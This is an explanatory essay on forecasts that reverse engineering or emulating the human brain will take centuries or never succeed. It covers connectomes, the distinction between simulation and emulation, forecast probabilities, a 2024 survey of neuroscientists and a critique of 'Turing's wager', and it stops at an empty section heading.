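# Forecasts that reverse engineering the human brain will take centuries or never happen, and how they are justified

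## What does it mean to reverse engineer the brain, and what does "centuries, if ever" predict?

Reverse engineering the brain means working out how it produces behaviour, well enough to explain or rebuild the brain. The phrase comes from engineering, where it means taking apart a device without having its design plans. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette explains that evolution takes the engineer's place in this analogy. No plans exist, so scientists open the brain and try to guess its mechanisms.

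Some neuroscientists and commentators expect that reverse engineering the brain will take centuries or never be finished. Others have predicted a few decades. Judging these forecasts requires knowing what would count as finishing and what a forecaster who says "centuries, if ever" is predicting.

### Neurons, maps and recordings

Neurons are the cells that carry signals in a nervous system, using brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's fibre to a synapse, the junction with another neuron, where it usually releases a chemical that makes the second neuron more or less likely to spike.

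The usual figure for a human brain is 86 billion neurons, from a 2009 study of four male brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) notes that four brains can support only a rough estimate. On those data the true average could lie anywhere between 73 and 99 billion, and a later study of five elderly women, using the same method, gives 61 to 73 billion. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the usual figure. A difference of less than a factor of two would hardly affect a forecast of centuries. The brain has far more synapses than neurons, 100 trillion according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Discovering how the brain gives rise to complex behaviour*. By comparison, the adult hermaphrodite of the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons among its 959 body cells, according to *Developmental trajectory of Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system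 governs its structural organization* (2019).

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers make one. They chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

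Neural recording measures the activity of neurons in a living animal, with electrodes or with fluorescent molecules that light up when a cell is active. The largest recordings follow about a million neurons in a mouse, around 1% of its brain. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time while distinguishing individual cells. Researchers need recordings as well as wiring maps, because a wiring map does not show how strongly or how fast the connected cells respond to each other.

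### Four goals under one name

Writers use "reverse engineering the brain" for quite different achievements. In the Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Brain's Algorithms* (2020) it means finding the rules and patterns that control the brain. In Scientific American's *The ultimate hack*, from 2009, it means building a digital model that replicates all the brain's functions. Forecasts run together at least four goals:

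- a complete explanation at every level, from molecules to behaviour, with nothing left out;
- the general principles by which brains develop, learn and compute;
- a full mathematical description, meaning the equations and numbers that fix how every part of a brain changes from moment to moment;
- a working emulation, a running model that does what the brain does through the same internal causes.

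Someone can know the general principles of a system and little else about it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) discuss an artificial neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Fewer than 100 lines of code define the network and its training procedure, and students learn how they work in a term. Training then sets millions of numerical weights. Someone who has the code but neither the weights nor the training pictures knows the principles but has no description of the trained network, let alone a copy.

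Someone who has an artificial neural network's architecture and weights has a complete mathematical description of it. But in 2019 Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who could explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. They think understanding requires a description compact enough to communicate. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at noughts and crosses, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. They conjecture that brains are like Go in this respect, because so much of what a brain holds comes from a complicated world, and that the rules of learning and development will be far easier to understand than what they produce. They acknowledge that real brains may have features, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks.

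For an artificial network, the description is also a working copy, since a computer can run it. This may not be true for a brain. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimates that an emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ million instructions per second, roughly what a model that tracks proteins would need. If brains did require that much detail, scientists might one day have the equations but no computer that could run them.

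A computer chip already has a working emulation that doesn't explain how the chip works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64 as a stand-in for a brain. Enthusiasts had photographed the silicon and traced all 3,510 transistors and their wiring, in enough detail to simulate the chip wire by wire and run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. Jonas and Kording then applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the simulated chip. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one. The transistors carry out elementary operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that some were specialized for Donkey Kong. None of the methods recovered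 the account of registers and logic gates that engineering students learn.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, base their proposal on this separation. In their view, an emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how those parts change, and it may run correctly without anyone understanding why it is intelligent. They say researchers must still know which data are relevant and enough about behaviour to test the result.

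A complete explanation would include the general principles, so it is less independent of the other goals. But it would not provide a copy of any particular brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that emulating a brain requires both a model of how neurons function and a scan of that brain's specific connectivity, and that even a perfect version of one is useless for emulation without the other.

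The same person can answer both "never" and "yes" when asked whether we will understand the brain, depending on what "understand" means. Pieter Goltstein, one of twelve neuroscientists in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), thinks nobody will understand every detail at every level, but that basic principles are certainly within reach.

### Simulation and emulation

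A simulation of a brain matches its outputs but doesn't necessarily reproduce the internal processes that cause them. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those processes at a chosen level of detail. A whole brain emulation does this for an entire brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

Their example is a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns in text, trained on one person's diary. It can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions because those are patterns in the text. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a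 great many different brain states are compatible with the same text.

Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction in symbols. Let the brain have a state x(t), inputs I and outputs O(t), where

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model has its own state X(t) and update rule, X(t+1) = m(I, X(t)). It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if m is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

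The "chosen level of detail" could also mean many things. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract modules down to quantum interactions. Most participants in their 2007 workshop expected the right level to be between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two people who agree that emulation is the goal may therefore have projects of very different sizes in mind.

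### Timing and the probability of ever

"Centuries" is a claim about timing. "If ever" is a claim about the probability of ever, that is, the probability that somebody reaches the goal at any time, however late. Write p for the probability of ever, and F(t) for the probability that success has come by time t, assuming that it comes at all. Then

chance of success by time t = p × F(t).

As t grows, F(t) approaches 1 and the product approaches p. The conditional median is the time at which F(t) reaches one half, the date by which success is as likely as not, assuming it ever happens.

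Suppose a forecaster sets p at 0.6 and the conditional median at 150 years, and gives F a lognormal shape, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, with a log standard deviation of 1. These inputs are illustrative and not based on evidence about brains. With them, about two thirds of the successful cases fall between 55 and 408 years from now.

Fifty years lies 1.10 standard deviations below the 150-year median, because ln(50/150) is −1.10. On the bell curve, F(50) is therefore 0.136, so the chance of success within 50 years is 0.6 × 0.136, or about 8%. The unconditional median is the date by which success is as likely as not, allowing for the possibility that it never happens. It requires p × F(t) = 0.5, so F(t) must equal 0.833. That point is 0.967 standard deviations above the 150-year median, at 150 × e^0.967, or about 395 years.

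A forecaster with the same beliefs could thus honestly answer "150 years" to one question and "395 years" to another, though most listeners would not tell the two questions apart. The second figure is also very sensitive to p. It is nearly 1,200 years if p is 0.51, and there is no finite median if p is 0.5 or below, because the chance of success never rises above one half.

This happens with real models too. Sandberg's 2014 model of human whole brain emulation draws 100,000 random scenarios for computing power, scanning and neuroscience. In its main version, 20% of scenarios never succeed because computers never become good enough, and the median arrival among the rest is 2064. With an older set of computing data, 51% never succeed, so there is no unconditional median, but the conditional median is 2059, five years earlier. Sandberg warns against taking the failure rates as serious estimates.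 He also leaves out the possibility that emulation is impossible for some deeper reason, such as brains not being computable, arguing that it would not change the arrival date if emulation is feasible. That is correct for the conditional median, but including it would lower p and therefore the chance of success by any given date.

Surveys can also blur the distinction. Neuroscientists surveyed in *What are memories made of?* could give the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that a human whole brain emulation would exist, or answer "Never". The median answers were 2075, 2125 and 2200. A respondent who thinks emulation has a 40% chance of ever happening must answer "Never" to the 50% question, even if she thinks any success will come by 2060. A colleague who thinks emulation is impossible would give the same answer to that question.

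A single near-term probability also isn't enough to tell which view a forecaster holds. The three forecasters below are again illustrative and have the same lognormal spread, and all of them give about an 8% chance of reverse engineering the brain in the next 50 years.

| Probability of ever | Conditional median | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 300 years | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
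| 1.0 | 200 years | 8% | 66% | 200 years |
| 0.6 | 150 years | 8% | 45% | 395 years |
| 0.1 | 20 years | 8% | 10% | none |

Waiting is a slow way to tell whether the middle forecaster or a rival is right. In the worked example, if 50 years pass without success and nothing else is learned, the probability that the brain is ever reverse engineered falls from 0.60 to about 0.56.

### What a checkable forecast has to state

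For others to be able to check a forecast, the forecaster has to name the goal and the test of success. Sandberg and Bostrom offer a series of increasingly demanding tests for emulation. A "functional" brain emulation produces basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning. An "individual" emulation also keeps most of the memories and skills of the scanned brain. Researchers could pass one test long before they pass the next.

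Tests for an explanation are harder to agree on. Cashin-Garbutt (2022) interviewed nine neuroscientists for *What does it mean to understand the brain?* One of them, Joe Paton, asks whether we can build a brain. Arjun Bharioke told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre that a replica would not satisfy him, and that he would want to predict what a given neuron in a circuit will do. Botond Roska, in the same collection, thinks that we will never know when we have understood the brain. If he is right, we cannot check any forecast of when we will completely understand it.

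A forecast needs to give the probability that reverse engineering the brain ever succeeds separately from the dates, and to state what it assumes about money and the survival of science. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Predicting that the work will take centuries at that level of staffing is different from predicting that it will take centuries with a large international programme. Sandberg explicitly assumes a computing budget of between a million and a billion dollars and a serious start on scanning research within 30 years.

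We also can't assume that science will survive for several hundred years. A p of 0.6 could mean a 60% chance that the goal is feasible, with research certain to continue until somebody reaches it, or an 80% chance that it is feasible and a 75% chance that, if so, people work on it for long enough. In both cases, evidence about neurons helps us estimate feasibility, but not whether laboratories will still be paying for the work in 2300.

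## Who has forecast centuries or never, and what reasons did they give?

People who expect the work to take centuries have mostly said so in interviews, newspaper essays and short articles for the public, which don't require definitions or calculations. Torsten Wiesel, who won a Nobel Prize in 1981 for his research on vision, gave his forecast to the science journalist John Horgan in 1998. Horgan quoted it in 2013, along with his own forecast, in Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense When We Don't Even Know the "Neural Code"?* Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, wrote in the New York Times in 2015 about mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer, usually by emulating their brain. BioEdge's *Mind the gap* reprints the passages with the dates he forecast. Dobromir Rahnev, who studies perception, answered a 15-year-old's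 question about uploading in Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025).

In August 2025 the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre published twelve neuroscientists' views on whether we will ever understand the brain. In 2026 six MIT researchers discussed mind uploading in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* The Allen Institute in Seattle took a much more optimistic position in a May 2026 article.

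| Who and when | Goal | Horizon | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torsten Wiesel, 1998 | Understanding the brain | At least a century, maybe a millennium | Brain science is only beginning |
| John Horgan, 2013 | Cracking the neural code | Maybe a century or longer | Several candidate codes, none established |
| Kenneth Miller, 2015 | Connectomes the size of a brain | Centuries, as a "wild guess" | Nobody has a realistic estimate |
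| Kenneth Miller, 2015 | Uploading a mind | Perhaps thousands or millions of years | Too much detail to preserve and model |
| Median survey respondent, 2024 | Human whole brain emulation | Even odds by about 2125 | None reported |
| Dobromir Rahnev, 2025 | Uploading a mind | Not within 100 years, possibly within 200 | Nobody knows how brains compute or how much detail matters |
| Seven of the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's twelve, 2025 | Complete understanding | Never | Complexity, and questions without end |
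| McGovern Institute's six, 2026 | Uploading a mind | No date, and nobody says never | Missing data, and no agreed theory of consciousness |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | Human brain emulation | Likely a few decades | Progress in recording, mapping and computing |

### What the long dates refer to

Wiesel was complaining about the Decade of the Brain, a campaign for brain research that the US Congress had proclaimed for the 1990s. He called it "foolish" and told Horgan that scientists "need at least a century, maybe even a millennium". The goal of understanding the brain comes from Horgan's paraphrase, and neither man said what would count as reaching it. Wiesel gave no probability for either timescale. Counting from 1998, his forecast can fail only if somebody understands the brain before 2098, and other people would have to agree that this had happened.

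Horgan's own forecast is narrower and concerns the neural code, the rules by which brains turn spikes into perceptions, memories and decisions. He wrote that some neuroscientists fear a very long search for it, "Maybe a century or longer". Even after finding the code, researchers could still be far from a complete explanation of the brain or a working emulation. Three years earlier, in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, Horgan had attacked claims that artificial brains were close. He gave no date of his own and allowed that such claims might someday come true.

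Miller wrote that nobody had a realistic estimate of how long brain-size connectomes would take, and that his own wild guess was centuries. On uploading, he expected it to be a very long time before anyone could preserve a brain well enough for some later civilisation, "perhaps thousands or even millions of years from now", to recreate the mind. The quoted phrase refers to when that civilisation might have the ability, and is not a forecast that the work will take so long.

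Miller's readers blurred these distinctions. BioEdge printed excerpts from his essay under the line "Uploading our minds to a computer could take centuries", which applies to uploading a guess he made about connectomes. The Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research into preserving brains after death, took him to mean that an emulation project could last thousands or millions of years. But its reply, *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*, also quotes him as seeing no reason in principle why uploading could not be achieved "in the very far future", so he was not predicting "never".

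Ten years later, Rahnev thought that a complete map of the human brain might be possible in a few decades, much sooner than Miller's guess. But he would be "shocked" if uploading worked within 100 years. He thought it might work within 200, and he fully expected it to happen one day. In the terms used earlier, he gives uploading a high probability of ever happening, and his conditional median is more than a century away.

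Horgan, Miller and Rahnev were all responding to much shorter forecasts. Horgan was disputing Henry Markram's 2009 claim that he could build a human brain in ten years. Miller was responding to Ray Kurzweil's prediction of uploading by 2045, a date Rahnev also mentions. Even a good argument that the work will take more than ten or thirty years doesn't show that it will take a hundred. Haim Sompolinsky, a brain researcher whom Horgan quotes, dismissed as "a fantasy" the idea that Markram's Human Brain Project would reverse-engineer the human brain in computers within a decade, but he proposed no date of his own.

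### "Never" and complete understanding

Seven of the twelve neuroscientists rule out a full understanding of the brain. The editors at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre put only three of their answers, those of Julia Harris, Mark Walton and Botond Roska, under the heading "Never". The other four are Martin Munz, Peter Dayan, Pieter Goltstein and Ehud Ahissar. Ahissar's answer is under "Eventually!" but begins "It will take forever."

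Of the other five, Emily Murphy and Teresa Guillamón Vivancos doubt that a full understanding is possible. Megha Sehgal says only that she doesn't expect it in her lifetime. Arjun Bharioke makes no forecast, and Dileep George thinks the timing is too hard to predict. None of the twelve gives a number of years.

Most of the seven who say never also expect some lesser kind of understanding. Roska thinks we may one day know what neural circuits do at the resolution of single cells. Walton expects neuroscience to explain some building blocks of human culture, such as our appreciation of music, but not how great novels come about. Ahissar expects practical understanding that will help engineers build robots and help people with impaired perception or speech. Dayan hopes that in the medium term neuroscientists will understand enough to make predictions in psychiatry and design treatments.

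Dayan also puts the chance of a "complete" understanding, in the demanding sense of one that leaves nothing underspecified, at essentially zero. But he points out that scientists in any field rarely claim to have finished. Particle physicists have a very predictive model and are still working on the parts that seem to be untrue. If particle physics doesn't meet this standard either, then not meeting it is little evidence about brains in particular, and no evidence about whether somebody will emulate one.

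No one in the McGovern Institute collection, where the question was about uploading, says it will never happen. Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how, given current knowledge, but adds "never say never". Catherine Liang, a PhD student, thinks whole brain emulation may become a reality if consciousness depends mainly on how the brain is functionally organised. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a postdoctoral researcher, accepts that a very detailed simulation could in theory be conscious but doesn't know how anyone would measure it.

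The contrast between the two groups is only suggestive, because their institutes' editors chose whom to ask. Five of the six at McGovern work in two laboratories, Fiete's and Edward Boyden's. The two from Boyden's, Jeffrey Brown and Davy Deng, are PhD students who work on wiring diagrams and digital brains, and they are hardly typical. Deng says people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, whereas people in Boston tend to give him suspicious looks.

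But both attitudes can exist in one institution. Another article from the Allen Institute quotes its neuroscientist Stephen Smith, who doubts that a simple, easily understood machine could explain all the richness of human experience. His doubt is compatible with the institute's confidence about emulation, since an emulation doesn't have to be simple or easy to understand.

### What 312 neuroscientists expected

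The survey is better evidence of what neuroscientists think, because Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues used a rule to choose whom to ask and asked everyone the same questions. Between August and October 2024, they emailed researchers who study engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and people whose email addresses appeared in the 2022 to 2024 abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They offered the first group $75 and the second $20 for finishing the survey. Thirty-three of the 273 engram researchers with working addresses responded (12.1%), as did 279 of the 3,830 people from COSYNE (7.3%).

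Their definition of a whole brain emulation required behaviour indistinguishable from the original's, a strict standard close to Sandberg and Bostrom's "individual" emulation. Respondents also gave dates for emulating a *C. elegans* and a mouse, at the same three levels of confidence as the human dates mentioned earlier.

| Median answer | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
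| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These years are approximate because respondents had to pick the closest option from a list that ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095 and then offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". An answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137, and anyone who agreed with Wiesel's forecast of a millennium had to choose between 2200 and "Never". The 50% median for humans is well before 2200, so this limit doesn't affect it. But the 90% median is 2200, and some of the people who chose that year may have had a much later date in mind.

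The neuroscientists surveyed typically expected human emulation to take about a century, and only 10.3% gave it less than a 10% chance of ever being achieved. Anyone who answered the 90% question with a year, however late, was at least 90% confident that it would happen eventually. If "Never" was ranked after 2200, as its place in the list suggests, the median answer of 2200 means that at least half of those answering gave human emulation at least a 90% chance of ever being achieved.

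Other answers are hard to reconcile with that confidence. Respondents estimated the probability that someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduces an animal's long-term memory behaviour, given a complete structural map of its brain and detailed recordings of its cells. The median was 62%, or 40% if the recordings came only from other members of the species. Nobody should be more confident that a thing will exist than that it is possible. The medians may come from different people, and some respondents may have pictured other data or a looser kind of emulation. In their comments, some questioned what counts as an emulation. Still, the mismatch is a reason to treat the dates as rough impressions.

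The survey's findings on expertise mainly concern whether a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Engram researchers gave a median of 30% and COSYNE researchers 50%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Self-rated expertise in memory, preservation or neural modelling made no significant difference either. People who claimed more expertise in memory storage were slightly less inclined to think that someone could build an emulation from a preserved brain without earlier recordings from the same animal. These findings don't show whether experts and non-experts agree about dates.

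More than nine in ten of the people invited didn't take part, which is a serious weakness. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so strong opinions about emulation are unlikely to have decided who started the survey. They could have affected who finished it, because the section on emulation was the fifth of six and 82 of the 312 didn't answer all the mandatory questions. People who left after the opening questions about themselves didn't differ significantly from those who finished in age, education, publications or research approach, but the two groups may still have had different opinions about emulation.

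If all 82 dropouts had thought human emulation very unlikely, the group holding that view would have grown only from about 24 people (10.3%) to about a third of the 312. This kind of calculation can't set a useful limit for the thousands who never replied. COSYNE also attracts people who model brains mathematically, and they may find emulation more plausible than other neuroscientists would.

All three authors have ties to brain preservation. Kendziorra belongs to the European Biostasis Foundation (biostasis means preserving people in the hope of reviving them later). McKenzie discloses in *how likely is brain preservation to work* (2024) that he works for Oregon Brain Preservation, a non-profit that offers the service. Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. In *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* (2025),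 he presents the survey as evidence on the prospects of preservation.

People who preserve brains benefit if neuroscientists believe that emulation will come eventually, but they have less need for it to come soon, because a preserved brain can wait. If their interest affected the results, it probably did so through the background pages on preservation and emulation that respondents read before giving their dates. The questions and results have been published, so other researchers could repeat the survey with different background material.

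### The case for a few decades

Ed Muir, a communications specialist at the Allen Institute, writes that most scientists used to regard a digital human brain as science fiction. He says they now see emulation as a matter of "when, not if", and that it is likely a few decades away. He was reporting on work by Zanichelli and colleagues, and one co-author, Anton Arkhipov, is an investigator at the institute.

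Muir argues mostly from measured progress. Researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons at once as they could 25 years ago. They have gone from mapping a worm's connectome to mapping an adult fruit fly's, and costs have fallen sharply. Modellers can simulate entire small nervous systems and run simplified models on the scale of a mammal's brain. He reports an estimate that full emulations of the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly could be three to eight years away. That estimate can be checked by 2034.

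Muir says emulating the human brain would need something like an entire data centre and an unprecedented amount of money. Scientists would also have to infer what many neurons do from their connections and molecules, because they couldn't record them all. He doesn't explain how he gets from these requirements to a figure of a few decades. In his subtitle, he writes only that human emulation "might happen in our lifetime", which is more cautious than "when, not if".

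The survey doesn't support Muir's description of what scientists in general believe. Its median respondent gave human brain emulation only a 10% chance by 2075. Opinions may have changed since 2024, and Muir's sources know the recent technical work better than most COSYNE participants do. But people who write reports on brain emulation probably already thought it worth pursuing.

Even supporters of brain emulation expect it to be difficult or slow. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, compares human emulation to a "moon shot" that would need significant resources over decades. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls human-scale emulation in our lifetime "a monumental task" and says it requires both technical breakthroughs and an effort to industrialise neuroscience. In Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?*, the philosopher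 David Chalmers, then 50, expected the issues around uploading to become practical "sometime in the next century or so", too late for him.

In its 2015 reply to Miller, the foundation expected validated models of long-term memory storage within a decade, starting with well-studied circuits in simple animals. In 2025 Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the foundation's aims, found no consensus on which physical features of the brain store memories. The foundation seems to have been too optimistic about this step.

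### The kinds of reason they give

Several speakers argue from what neuroscientists don't yet know. Horgan's article in Scientific American does so in the most detail. In the 1920s Edgar Adrian found that touch-sensitive neurons fire faster under greater pressure, which suggests that the rate of spikes carries the message. But their timing may matter too. If 1 stands for a spike and 0 for a gap, 010101 and 100011 both contain three spikes, so they mean the same thing in a rate code but could mean different things in a timing code. Other researchers have proposed that the message lies in many neurons firing together, or in the electromagnetic fields they produce. Horgan adds that brains may devise new codes for new stimuli, as research on artificial cochleas suggests.

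He contrasts this with the Human Genome Project, which started decades after biologists had deciphered the genetic code. Without a neural code, he argues, modellers don't know what to put into a simulation and what to leave out. This was a good reason to doubt that a ten-year project would succeed, but it can't be used to estimate how long the search will last, because the discovery might come next year or in three centuries.

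Rahnev argues similarly in the Georgia Tech article that someone who knows how cars work can build a new one more easily than someone who has to copy an existing car blindly, and that nobody yet knows how brains produce thoughts. Sehgal says that neuroscientists barely understand how a single neuron computes. Brown points out that they don't even have a list of all the circuits in the human brain.

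Complexity is a separate reason, because it would remain a problem even if scientists knew the code. Roska expects that after explaining circuits, neuroscientists would have to work through each cell, gene and protein and their interactions. Goltstein thinks studying the brain at a smaller scale is no easier, since a single cell is also an incredibly complex machine. Miller applies the point to emulation, because synapses, and the dendrites on which neurons receive signals, constantly adapt to their electrical and chemical "experience". A connectome might therefore give the average strength of a connection, while the actual strength keeps changing.

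The Brain Preservation Foundation answers that modellers already include hundreds of aspects of a neuron and can add whatever else turns out to matter. It adds that brains are noisy and highly redundant, so they probably don't depend on the details of individual molecules. The first argument helps to show that emulation is possible but does little to show that it is near, because researchers would have to measure each added feature across a whole brain. If the second is right, it would shorten the work considerably. Both the foundation and Rahnev concede that how much detail an emulation needs is still an open question.

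Deng, in the McGovern Institute collection, points to slow progress on a small animal, *C. elegans*. Researchers have its complete wiring diagram but haven't managed to emulate its brain activity. He says they also need the chemical signatures of the connections and recordings from the whole animal as it behaves, but he doesn't conclude that human emulation will take centuries.

Some of the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre neuroscientists say never because research has no natural end. Guillamón Vivancos finds that every discovery opens many more questions, and Munz wonders when it makes sense to stop asking them. Ahissar describes science as a loop between theory and experiment that gets closer to the truth without fully reaching it. These reasons suggest that neuroscientists will always have work to do, but they don't apply to an emulation, which somebody could finish and test while many questions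 remained unanswered.

Others suspect that people's ability to understand the brain is limited. Guillamón Vivancos isn't sure that we can fully understand something we didn't make. Goltstein mentions a philosophical argument that no system can fully describe itself from within. Murphy thinks that no single human brain could comprehend such complexity, and that our language for discussing the brain may hold us back more than our technical skill does. Walton observes that people have studied the humanities for much longer than neuroscience without approaching an understanding of human culture. Jasanoff thinks that why we feel things doesn't seem reducible to more basic facts the way digestion does. If he is right, even an emulation that passed every test of behaviour wouldn't explain why we feel things.

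George gives a social reason. Someone has to assemble a team with the right perspective and keep it working on the right targets for long enough, and he admits that he might leave to build a start-up. He declines to give a date partly because managers and funders could make this obstacle smaller or larger.

Wiesel and Harris give little more than a judgement. Wiesel adds that brain science has barely begun, and Harris can't see a point at which we could say we had understood the brain. The survey's dates also come without reasons. Miller, Rahnev and Muir give reasons for expecting a longer or shorter wait, but none of them shows how those reasons lead to a number. Sandberg's model does calculate its dates from stated inputs, and the argument known as Turing's wager is an attempt to derive a long wait from the number of possible descriptions of a brain.

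## Does the brain's complexity show that the work will take centuries?

In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (2017), Thwaites, Soltan and two colleagues at Cambridge argue from the brain's complexity that a complete mathematical description of the human brain would take well over a thousand years. They credit the argument to Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, and to his 1950 essay *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which also introduced the Turing test.

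### Turing's wager

In that essay Turing describes a short program he wrote for the University of Manchester's computer. Given one number, the program returned another. According to Thwaites and colleagues, Turing bet that an investigator would need at least a thousand years to guess the calculations in between. They think the brain must be harder still to work out, because it takes in signals from tens of thousands of sensory receptors and performs far more complicated calculations on them than any single programmer could write.

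The philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot (2023), in *Turing’s Wager?*, who reject the argument, set it out like this:

1. It would take at least 1,000 years to work out the calculations in Turing's program.
2. The calculations in the brain are far more complicated than those in Turing's program.
3. Therefore, it would take well over 1,000 years to work out the calculations in the brain.

The argument for this is that the brain has too many possible descriptions for anyone to search through them and find the right one in a practical amount of time. Thwaites and colleagues say that an investigator might have to test more candidates for Turing's program than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is plausible because Turing said his program used 1,000 units of storage, and each unit on the Manchester computer held 40 bits. There are 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill 40,000 bits, a number with more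 than 12,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

Thwaites and colleagues concede that neuroscientists have two advantages over Turing's investigator. Neuroscientists can take measurements inside the brain, which lets them rule out many equations, and their computers can test thousands of predictions a second. But Thwaites and colleagues don't expect either advantage to make much difference in the foreseeable future. Somebody also has to think of the equations to test. Three of the most popular searches in the Kymata Atlas, a Cambridge database of equations for brain processes, are "morality", "consciousness" and "ego", and Thwaites and colleagues say nobody has yet described any of these with an equation.

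They don't conclude that the task is impossible, "only that it is time-consuming". They advise working on models with a medical or technical use, and on basic principles that would reduce the number of equations left to test.

### What Turing used the program for

Copeland and Proudfoot found no such argument in Turing's writings. The program first appears in notes of a discussion at Manchester on 27 October 1949. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, claimed that a machine can be fully specified and a mind can't. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. His program was a counterexample to that reasoning, because other people couldn't work out its specification from its behaviour, but it had one, since Turing had written the program.

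Turing used the program for the same purpose in 1950, when he answered the argument that people can't be machines because no complete set of laws governs their behaviour. He objected that we know of no circumstances in which we could say "We have searched enough. There are no such laws." Thwaites and colleagues quote only the first of those sentences and present it as a comment on an endless search for the mathematics of the mind. The second sentence shows that Turing was warning against concluding from a failed search that no such laws exist.

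Turing was attacking the claim that observers should be able to learn enough about such a machine to predict it "within a reasonable time, say a thousand years". The thousand years was a generous allowance to his opponents, not an estimate. Copeland and Proudfoot add that Turing wrote in about 1947 that he was more interested in modelling the action of the brain than in the practical uses of computers. They admit that nobody can say what he would have thought of today's large brain projects.

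### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

The argument could be good even if Turing never made it, so Copeland and Proudfoot test it by granting both premises. They think the conclusion doesn't follow, because the program may have been a cipher.

Turing had broken German ciphers during the war and afterwards consulted for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A program that turns one sixteen-figure number into another is well suited to encrypting messages, and the Manchester computer had ample storage to imitate a wartime cipher machine. Copeland and Proudfoot doubt that anyone will ever find out how the program worked, but their argument requires only that it could have been a cipher. The designer of a cipher tries to make its workings impossible to infer, so a cipher can take longer to analyse than a much more complicated system that nobody tried to disguise.

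The German cipher machine that British codebreakers called Tunny is a real example of added complexity making a machine easier to analyse. It had twelve wheels. Ten of them generated digits that the machine added to the message, and the other two made some of the ten move irregularly. This irregular movement, which the manufacturer's engineers presumably thought would make the cipher more secure, introduced a serious weakness that the codebreakers at Bletchley Park used to break Tunny. Donald Michie, one of those codebreakers, later judged that they would almost certainly never have broken a version with only the ten wheels.

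Someone could repair the argument by adding the premise that the brain is at least as hard to read as a cipher, but Turing's program is no evidence for that claim about brains.

The enormous number of candidates doesn't show that the search would be long, because it would be just as large if Turing's program had merely added one to every number. How long a search takes depends mainly on whether the searcher can tell when a guess is partly right. Someone who has to find 40,000 unknown bits and can test only complete guesses needs up to 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ tests. If they can check the bits in separate groups of ten, each of the 4,000 groups has 1,024 possible settings, so they need at most about 4.1 million tests. At 1,000 tests a second, that takes about 68 minutes.

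### How much does looking inside the brain help?

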